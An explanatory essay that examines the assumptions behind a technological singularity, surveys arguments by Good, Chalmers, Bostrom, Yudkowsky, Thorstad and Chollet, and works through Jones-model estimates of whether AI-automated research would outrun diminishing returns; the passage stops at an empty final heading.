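# Testing the assumptions behind a technological singularity, and planning when it may or may not come

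## What is a singularity, and what would have to be true for one to happen?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and progress then becomes fast enough to transform society within years or even months. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen. They also use the word "singularity" to mean several different things, which makes their disagreements hard to follow.

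In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving normally, for instance by growing to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to technology. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in the obituary *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. That conversation was about technology in general, but the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) made superhuman intelligence the essence of the event in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge thought such intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, links between brains and machines, or biology, and wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

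The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in a 2005 book. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes the book's definition of the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Growth will look vertical, according to the first chapter in the Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, but mathematically the rates "will still be finite".

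### Three meanings of one word

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were blending distinct ideas about the singularity into one. His complaint still holds, and three meanings in particular need to be kept separate.

The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for machines that design better machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. This second definition is far stricter, and "finite-time blow-up" is a clearer name for what it describes.

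A singularity can also mean that growth in world output keeps accelerating. History offers a partial precedent. A graph in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* shows world output almost flat from the year 1 to about 1800, then climbing to over $100 trillion by 2015. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus devised statistical tests for a singularity in this sense. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that these tests do not distinguish growth that merely keeps accelerating from growth that reaches infinity by some date.

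The remaining meaning of "singularity" is unpredictability. Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". The strong form of this view rests on the claim that nobody can foresee the choices of a mind much cleverer than their own. Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong forms of the different meanings contradict each other. For example, anyone who extends today's exponential curves to predict what computers will do in 2099 assumes both that the future is predictable and that smarter minds will not change how fast the curves rise.

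Defining a singularity as unpredictability leaves very little to test. Combining the other two meanings gives a more specific claim, that a singularity is an intelligence explosion whose effects spread widely enough to transform society within years or months. An explosion whose effects stayed inside laboratories would not qualify.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Reaching AGI would not necessarily lead to a singularity. It would add a great many capable workers to AI research, but we still wouldn't know whether they could make progress accelerate, for how long, or how that would affect the rest of the world. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treated the two separately, saying that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI that improves AI probably will not set off an intelligence explosion.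 The acceleration could also begin before AGI exists. Chan and colleagues expect that AI might take over AI research before most other work, because the job is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success.

### How AI research works

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the model text, code or practice problems, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The algorithms are the structure of the function, the rule for adjusting its numbers, and the order and mixture of the training data.

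Researchers improve the recipe mostly by trial. They test ideas on small models and put the changes that work into the next large training run. The gains are measured as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms brought a 700-fold reduction between 2019 and 2026 in the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on basic text prediction.

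All of this runs on computing power, or compute, which has three uses. Training compute builds the finished model. Experiment compute tests research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Inference compute runs trained models, either to answer customers or to do research.

The amount of computing capacity available to run AI models explains much of the interest in an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can process about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so this capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a model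 as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and no such workforce exists yet. If it did, it would produce better software, which would make the workforce larger or more able, allowing it to improve the software again.

If better algorithms, data and code can drive that loop while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, the result is a software-driven intelligence explosion. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* adds two slower versions, one in which AI must also design better chips and one in which it must also speed up the factories that make them. Those could still happen even if the software loop were too weak to cause an explosion alone.

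### Fading, exponential and accelerating growth

Suppose software quality takes one year to double the first time. Whether growth then fades or accelerates depends on how long the later doublings take. In the table, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last under fading growth, and 25% less time under accelerating growth.

| Doublings completed | Quality compared with the start | Fading: years elapsed | Exponential: years elapsed | Accelerating: years elapsed |
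|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.25 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.81 | 3 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 32 times | 8.21 | 5 | 3.05 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 33.3 | 10 | 3.77 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 343 | 20 | 3.99 |

For the first two years the three columns are hard to tell apart, especially with noisy measurements. Later they differ greatly. Fading growth never quite stops, but it takes more than three centuries to produce a millionfold improvement, while exponential growth takes twenty years.

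The total time in the accelerating column never reaches four years. The doublings take 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ years and so on, and that endless sum is exactly 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the first four years, by the end of which the quantity has passed every finite number. This is called finite-time blow-up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells an early version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, computers do the research that makes computers faster, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes half a year, and the total is again four years.

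No physical process can reach the infinity in this model. Some problems can't be solved until others are, chips have limited speed, and a finite world cannot hold infinite computing power. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the literal infinity. The model is still useful if it fits for a while, much as exponential growth fits the early spread of a disease but fails once most people have caught it.

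Ord also shows that shorter and shorter doublings do not always lead to blow-up, even in theory. If the doublings took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, growth would be faster than any exponential, but the times would add up to more than any limit, so growth would never reach infinity. A more practical obstacle is the time needed to go once round the loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If that time can never fall below, say, a week, only a limited number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so blow-up is impossible however large the gain per round. A loop takes seconds if it only involves rewriting the software around a model, months if it involves training a better model, and decades if it involves replacing the machines that print chips. Ord guesses that an explosion would take growth from an exponential at human speed to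 a much faster exponential at machine speed, followed by a plateau.

None of this makes an intelligence explosion safe to ignore. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, without changing the shape of the curve.

### The five assumptions

A singularity needs five things to be true together. They form a chain, and the scenario that follows depends on where the chain breaks.

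For a singularity to happen, AI must first be able to do AI research, including the parts that are hard to automate, such as deciding which experiments are worth running or finding out why a large training run has gone wrong. If people remain necessary for much of this work, AI will be a powerful tool, but progress will still depend on growth in staff, money and compute, and will probably be steady.

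The returns assumption is that, if automation succeeds, feedback will outweigh diminishing returns, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner even though the easy ideas are gone. Researchers summarise this balance in a number called the returns to research, or r, and progress accelerates on its own only if r is above 1. If r is lower, replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of artificial ones would still speed up progress, perhaps dramatically, but the acceleration would be temporary.

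The assumption of no bottleneck is that research is also not held back by anything that software cannot supply at will. Cunningham and colleagues work through a case in which training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one. If each process uses half of the compute, perfecting the improvable one cuts total compute by at most half, so efficiency can at most double before the acceleration ends. Experiment compute, data and the length of training runs could impose similar limits. The result is again a temporary acceleration, after which progress settles to the pace set by the scarce input.

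The automation, returns and no-bottleneck assumptions together imply self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. The duration assumption is that this acceleration can last because there is room for many doublings. Some kinds of improvement clearly lack that room. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can double in efficiency only once. Other algorithms, however, have improved by factors of many thousands. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but how far off those limits are is an open question. If they are close, AI progress will still accelerate, but only temporarily.

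Reach is the assumption that the gains spread beyond AI research. Narrow capabilities help with AI research and similar tasks whose results are easy to check, such as much of coding and mathematics. A loop that improves these need not improve the broad capabilities that matter across the economy. Chan and colleagues concede that even an AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. If reach is the only assumption that fails, the result is a narrow acceleration, meaning an intelligence explosion without a singularity.

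A broken link in the chain removes the feedback but does not by itself slow progress. Progress so far has come mainly from outside input, with the compute used for training growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Progress slows if that growth stalls for lack of money, electricity or chips and the feedback is too weak to make up for it.

### What each scenario would look like from inside

In a singularity, the time between one generation of AI and a clearly better one shrinks from months to weeks, and even people who have never used the systems notice the consequences. Medicines, materials and machines that would have taken decades to develop arrive within a year or two. Economic growth rises above its historical range. If a government takes eighteen months to pass a law on AI, the systems the law describes are many generations out of date by the time it passes.

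A temporary acceleration would at first feel the same as a singularity. AI releases would come closer together, each more impressive than the last, and forecasts would prove too low within months, but then the releases would slow down again. People living through the fast period could not be sure which of the two they were in. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A narrow acceleration would be easier to recognise, because AI systems would redesign their own training and solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not, while hospitals, building sites and courts changed at about their usual speed.

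Steady progress can be fast. Chan and colleagues describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and in this scenario that continues. Each year's models improve on the last by a similar proportion, with researchers, chips and budgets growing to match. Jobs and industries change a great deal over ten or twenty years. A company that plans two years ahead can predict the general direction, though it gets some details wrong.

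In a slowdown, new models cost more and differ less from the old ones, investors lose patience, and the largest training runs stop growing. Daily life may keep changing for years, since most organisations would still be learning to use what already exists. In 1993, Vinge imagined a similar outcome, in which hardware performance would level off because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep it rising. The world would have very powerful machines that never "woke up". Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

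## Can the question be settled by argument, or only by measurement?

For most of the time that people have debated an intelligence explosion, nobody had data on AI systems that do AI research. Supporters and sceptics had to reason from general principles, and their arguments still shape the debate. Each of the supporters' arguments relies on at least one empirical claim that logic alone cannot establish.

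### Machines that design better machines

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) quotes I. J. Good's 1965 argument, which is only a few lines long. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

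By definition, the machine is a better designer than any person, but it doesn't follow that it can design something better than itself, or that the improvements will stay large. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by 10%, the next improves on the first by 5%, the one after that by 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original makers.

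In a second paper, *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher raised at a discussion in Berkeley. The parody defines a superteacher as a teacher, trained by us, who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, though hardly anyone would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the limits of the human brain would eventually get in the way. AI design may well differ from teaching in these respects, but establishing that requires evidence about AI design, because Good's reasoning alone can't show it.

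Chalmers argues that people will build AI as intelligent as an average person within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will follow within decades of that. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent person's as that person's is beyond a mouse's. Each of the three premises holds only "absent defeaters", which are things that would keep intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as disasters, bans or a lack of interest.

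For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. For the second, he argues that methods such as machine learning usually leave room for improvement once they work. These are empirical claims, though modest ones over such long periods. The explosion comes from the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can then design another that is 10% more intelligent again, and the gains never shrink. Chalmers called this the most crucial assumption in his argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on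 it.

His main historical evidence for it is Alan Turing, who was only relatively slightly better at design than the average person, yet could design a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives two good reasons why this example can't support the thesis. First, it comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it isn't evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

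Chalmers also restated his argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. He thought science a more plausible candidate for the second ability than happiness. The restatement avoids disputes over what intelligence is, but its requirement that the two abilities rise together is an early form of the reach assumption.

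### Returns on intelligence

Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence.

Write *I* for the system's intelligence, and suppose that the AI does all the design work, so that optimization power is proportional to *I*. Everything then depends on recalcitrance:

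- If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and growth blows up in finite time.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the rate is constant, and growth is merely linear.

In Bostrom's model, recalcitrance falls and the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. By 17.9 months the gain is a thousandfold, and at 18 months the curve reaches infinity. He supported the model with Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity. If systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, their recalcitrance must have been falling. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. He cites an economic study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell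 eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Capacity kept doubling only because staff and spending increased hugely, so recalcitrance was rising.

Bostrom had other reasons to expect easy progress. Engineers might quickly speed up the first simulated brain, an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress, and a single clever piece of software might be all that is missing. Thorstad accepts that better data and simpler simulations would help, but finds no reason to think the gains would continue for long. He agrees that one piece of software could be all that is missing, but points out that Bostrom offered no evidence that this is likely.

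Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the same problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more an AI improves when it applies its improved thinking to AI design. He compared this to a nuclear pile, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows on its own if *k* is above 1. In the first self-sustaining pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asked whether the corresponding number for AI is below 1, slightly above it or far above it, and argued that it is far above.

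Much of his evidence comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements seem not to have become steeply harder to evolve. People also have roughly four times the cortex of chimpanzees and, in many important respects, achieve far more than four times as much. This is better evidence than one remark about Turing because it covers millions of years, but it doesn't settle whether such improvements will also be easy for engineers.

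### The case for doubt

Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. One is that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim, which deserves little credence until its proponents provide extraordinary evidence. But how extraordinary it is depends on what it is compared with. In a comment on *Summary*, an online outline of Thorstad's paper, one reader objected that world economic growth has itself accelerated over the long run, so continued acceleration would not be very surprising, though the reader conceded that this wouldn't in itself imply an explosion of intelligence. Thorstad is right that proponents must make the case, and that Chalmers and Bostrom had not made it. He goes too far when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", since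 a weak argument for a claim does not show that the claim is false.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He sees no reason for AI to be exempt, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

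The best reply is that research effort can grow faster than the difficulty of research. Suppose each doubling of software quality takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, but also doubles the amount of work that AI researchers do in a day. Each doubling then takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the one before, and progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work, it takes 125% as long, and progress slows. Diminishing returns are compatible with either outcome. Thorstad himself says that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research AI might supply. His objection therefore leaves the returns to research, r, to be estimated.

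Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for sustained growth. An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole runs only ten times as fast. That gain would be enormous, but it would happen only once. The acceleration would stop if researchers failed to get round even one important bottleneck. Thorstad has the better case on this point, at least until someone shows which bottlenecks software can remove.

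His argument from physical limits is less decisive. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out endless growth, but thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the limit. Both can be right, since a limit far above human ability would still allow a singularity. Neither can say how many doublings are left.

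The number of doublings a singularity would need is also unclear. Another reader of *Summary* asked why the growth must be sustained, when a few days might be enough for humans to lose control of events. Someone replied in the same thread by comparing a short acceleration to population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that performance grows far more slowly than computing power. He reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

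Whether a gain counts as linear, however, depends on the unit. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a fixed gap between two players means a fixed probability that the stronger one wins, so a program whose rating rises linearly multiplies its odds against its old self by the same factor with each equal gain. Computing power is also only one input. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Thorstad can fairly respond that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence should say what the unit is. Chalmers noticed that changing the scale can make his own argument fail, but he assumed that a suitable scale exists.

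### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, objected to the idea of a mind that improves alone. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky quotes much of Chollet's essay and responds line by line. Chollet's main point is that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. He argues that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would achieve very little, and that improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He also argues that civilisation as a whole already improves itself, at a roughly linear pace. Mind Matters (2018) approvingly quotes his observation that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than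 its own.

That observation is about single brains, each working for one lifetime. Automated research would involve a great many copies of an AI with access to most of what people have written, so we can infer little about it from the record of lone brains. An AI could also have surroundings. Chalmers had noted, in reply to earlier critics who made similar points, that engineers could give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems.

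Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs some experience, but denies that it must need a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Within three days it far surpassed human players, whose knowledge of the game had built up over many generations.

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that narrow capabilities can grow very fast, but it is weaker evidence about broad ones. Go has exact rules, and a program can play itself millions of times, with a clear winner each time. A new drug or law can't be tested as quickly or conclusively, so Chollet's emphasis on the environment is still a serious objection for broad capabilities. His claim that recent scientific progress has been linear is also well supported. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with it but attributes the pace to human bureaucracy, which is a guess.

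Chollet overreaches when he says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while using ordinary computers. He suggests that progress might speed up fiftyfold, with the rest of the gain lost to waiting. Chollet's claim implies almost no change, but neither of them had measured the effect.

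### Which claims could turn out to be wrong?

"A singularity will happen some day" is a poor claim to test. A singularity would confirm it, but no missed date could refute it, because one could always happen later. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in 1996, predicted a singularity by 2021. Both dates passed without refuting the broader claim. "A singularity will never happen" has the opposite problem, because one event could refute it but no amount of waiting could confirm it.

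Qualifications can also shield a claim from evidence. Chalmers's conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, and in 2012 he counted limited resources among them. If a chip shortage ended an acceleration before a singularity occurred, his conclusion could still be true. Yudkowsky saw a similar danger in the argument that a superintelligence might find sources of growth nobody has thought of, and he did not rest his case on it. He wrote that the argument seems impossible to defeat, and that such an argument is "insensitive to reality".

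The five assumptions are easier to test because each has measurable consequences, but they do not all become testable at the same time.

| When a test is possible | Assumption | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Automation | The share of AI research that AI can do without help, including the choice of experiments | The share stops rising, and people remain necessary for the same steps |
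| Now, in part | Reach | Whether gains in coding and mathematics come with gains in other kinds of work | The gap between narrow and broad capabilities keeps widening |
| As automation advances | Returns | The time each doubling of software quality takes when AI does most of the research and other inputs stay fixed | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| As automation advances | No bottleneck | The pace of progress when AI labour grows much faster than experiment compute | Ten times the labour brings hardly any extra progress |
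| During an acceleration | Duration | Whether the doublings keep getting shorter | They lengthen again after only a few rounds |
| During an acceleration | Reach, in full | Growth, new medicines and other changes outside AI | AI improves many times over while the rest of the economy changes at its usual speed |

Researchers can already estimate the returns to software research from its history, but people did nearly all of that work. The estimates apply to AI researchers only if the work gets harder for them at a similar rate. A direct test also has to distinguish speedups caused by feedback from those caused by outside help, such as a company hiring more staff or buying more chips. Bottlenecks can stay hidden while labour is scarce, just as a shortage of ovens won't show in a restaurant with only one cook.

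Duration is the hardest to test. Returns could fall below 1 long before software reaches any physical limit, and data from today's slower progress can't show where that will happen. Even during an acceleration, a few slow months might mean that the room for improvement has run out or only that a shipment of chips is late, so anyone who waits for a clear answer will get it after much of the change has happened.

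### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

A model that fits past data closely can fail badly outside the range of that data. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population would reach infinity by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

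Fermi's pile shows the opposite mistake. His team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then flattened. A curve fitted to those readings would have predicted another plateau. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the level would keep climbing.

Such failures happen partly because very different curves can look alike over a short range, as the fading and accelerating paths in the earlier table do at first. A close fit to the first two doublings is therefore no evidence about the twentieth.

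The process behind the data may also change. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas used this point to explain why a known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted. Economists had observed the trade-off while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped doing so to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old trade-off no longer held. Yudkowsky applies the same criticism to a chart by Kurzweil, which extended Moore's law at its usual rate to the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. He asks why the next generation of chips would take as long as it does with human engineers if minds running on such computers were designing it.

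The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, preferred to forecast from observed patterns, because theories about hidden causes are easy to invent and hard to check. Some psychological evidence supports him, since people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they plan it in detail. Hanson looked at earlier jumps in growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, and expected another, after which the world economy would take between a week and a month to double. Even a cautious reading of history can therefore produce a startling forecast, depending on which past events one uses for comparison.

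A model is more trustworthy if researchers have measured its parts separately and if it has correctly predicted results outside the data used to build it. Fermi's calculations met both standards. He understood how neutrons behave and predicted that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve the algorithms behind thought.

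## Would research done by AI outrun diminishing returns?

Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder in many fields other than AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one, and tracked both across industries, products and firms. In every case they examined, including the chip industry, which Thorstad cited against Bostrom, research effort had risen substantially while productivity had fallen sharply. Economists argued about these results, but Clancy's review of the same title for the OECD found considerable agreement about the data, which show that constant research effort does not bring constant progress.

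All of that research depended on human researchers, and better crops or chips do not produce more of them. Chan and colleagues note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. A more efficient AI model, however, lets the same chips run more artificial researchers. If efficiency doubled every four and a half months, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in two and a half years. Whether that would outrun diminishing returns depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

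### A model of the feedback loop

Nearly all the estimates for AI use an equation known as the Jones model, after Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. Write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour. The speed at which quality rises, dA/dt, is then:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) is the immediate effect of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which research gets harder. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate, or proportional improvement per month:

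growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, a doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. To keep growth steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means quality has to double λ/β times for each doubling of labour. This ratio is the returns to research, r. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of the labour behind it, provided that both have been steady. Under steady growth, cumulative research doubles as often as current labour does, so r is also the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

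Under full automation, better AI software increases the research effort available to improve it further. Suppose first that software improvements only reduce the computing power needed to run models. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though the workforce keeps growing.

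Chan and colleagues use the same equation for improvements that make models more capable instead of cheaper. To do this, they must also assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. For simplicity, they leave out limits on compute and data.

### How quickly would progress speed up?

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues took λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Recent estimates suggest that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, so the first doubling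 takes that long. After eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total, the pace has risen tenfold, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 1, then r is 0.8. This is close to the 0.825 that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found for computer chess, the kind of software with the best data. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last (a factor of 2^0.2), so the pace halves after five doublings, which take about 30 months.

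| Doublings completed | Quality compared with the start | Months if λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Months if λ = β | Months if λ = 0.8, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | 10.6 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 32 times | 14.1 | 22.5 | 30.3 |
| 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 40.5 | 75.1 |

The accelerating case should not be taken too literally, because the same arithmetic that gives a tenfold pace after 17 months gives infinite quality after 19. Economists built the equation for whole economies, where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill mention a version by the economist Phil Trammell in which a sudden, large increase in researchers can't raise quality immediately, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

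The 17-month figure is also much less certain than the claim that r is above 1, because r determines whether the doublings get shorter, but λ determines by how much. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though adding researchers made each one more productive. Ho and Whitfill describe exponents above 1 in earlier estimates as unrealistic. They say that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

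Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a much lower median of 0.3 for the immediate effect of extra labour, which allows for crowding and the need to run experiments. With this value and the r of 1.39 from the worked example, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and the pace takes about six years to rise tenfold. Two people who agree on r could therefore still disagree about whether to expect an explosion or a gradual acceleration.

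### What the history of AI software suggests

Ho and Whitfill estimated r in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. They measured output by the average rate at which each field had reduced the computing power needed for a given performance, and input by the number of papers listed under each field in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They then considered a wide range of values for λ and β and worked out which were most consistent with the growth rates of output and input.

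The central estimates of r for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% probability range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields, the ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both include values below 1, so the data are also compatible with a loop that fades. The three estimates are not independent, because they all rely on the same method and the same rough measure of research effort. If counting papers gives too high an r in one field, it could easily do so in all three.

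Ho and Whitfill tried a second approach, based on OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because that is roughly its share of research spending, and they put software progress at threefold a year. In natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, software grew by 1.1 a year and the weighted inputs by about 1.15. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues recommend a similar weighting by spending in their 2026 calibration of the whole feedback loop, but they add the compute that runs AI researchers as a separate input.

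That is just below the threshold, but the result depends heavily on the pace of software progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is tenfold a year when all kinds of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Tenfold progress would raise r to 2.0, while the ends of the range would give 0.6 and 3.4. The loop could therefore fade or explode, depending on where in this range the true figure lies.

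Better measurements of output can improve estimates of the returns to research. Chess programs have ratings that researchers can follow over time, whereas the data for most other AI fields consist of little more than one average growth rate. Using the chess ratings, Erdil and colleagues found that dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the returns for chess substantially. That makes the method suspect in other fields too, though a chess engine is a narrow piece of software and may be a poor guide to language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on the same body of estimates. It concludes that returns might be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, that the evidence isn't conclusive, and that developers should be prepared for the possibility. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it isn't a forecast that such growth will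 happen.

### Where the estimates could be wrong

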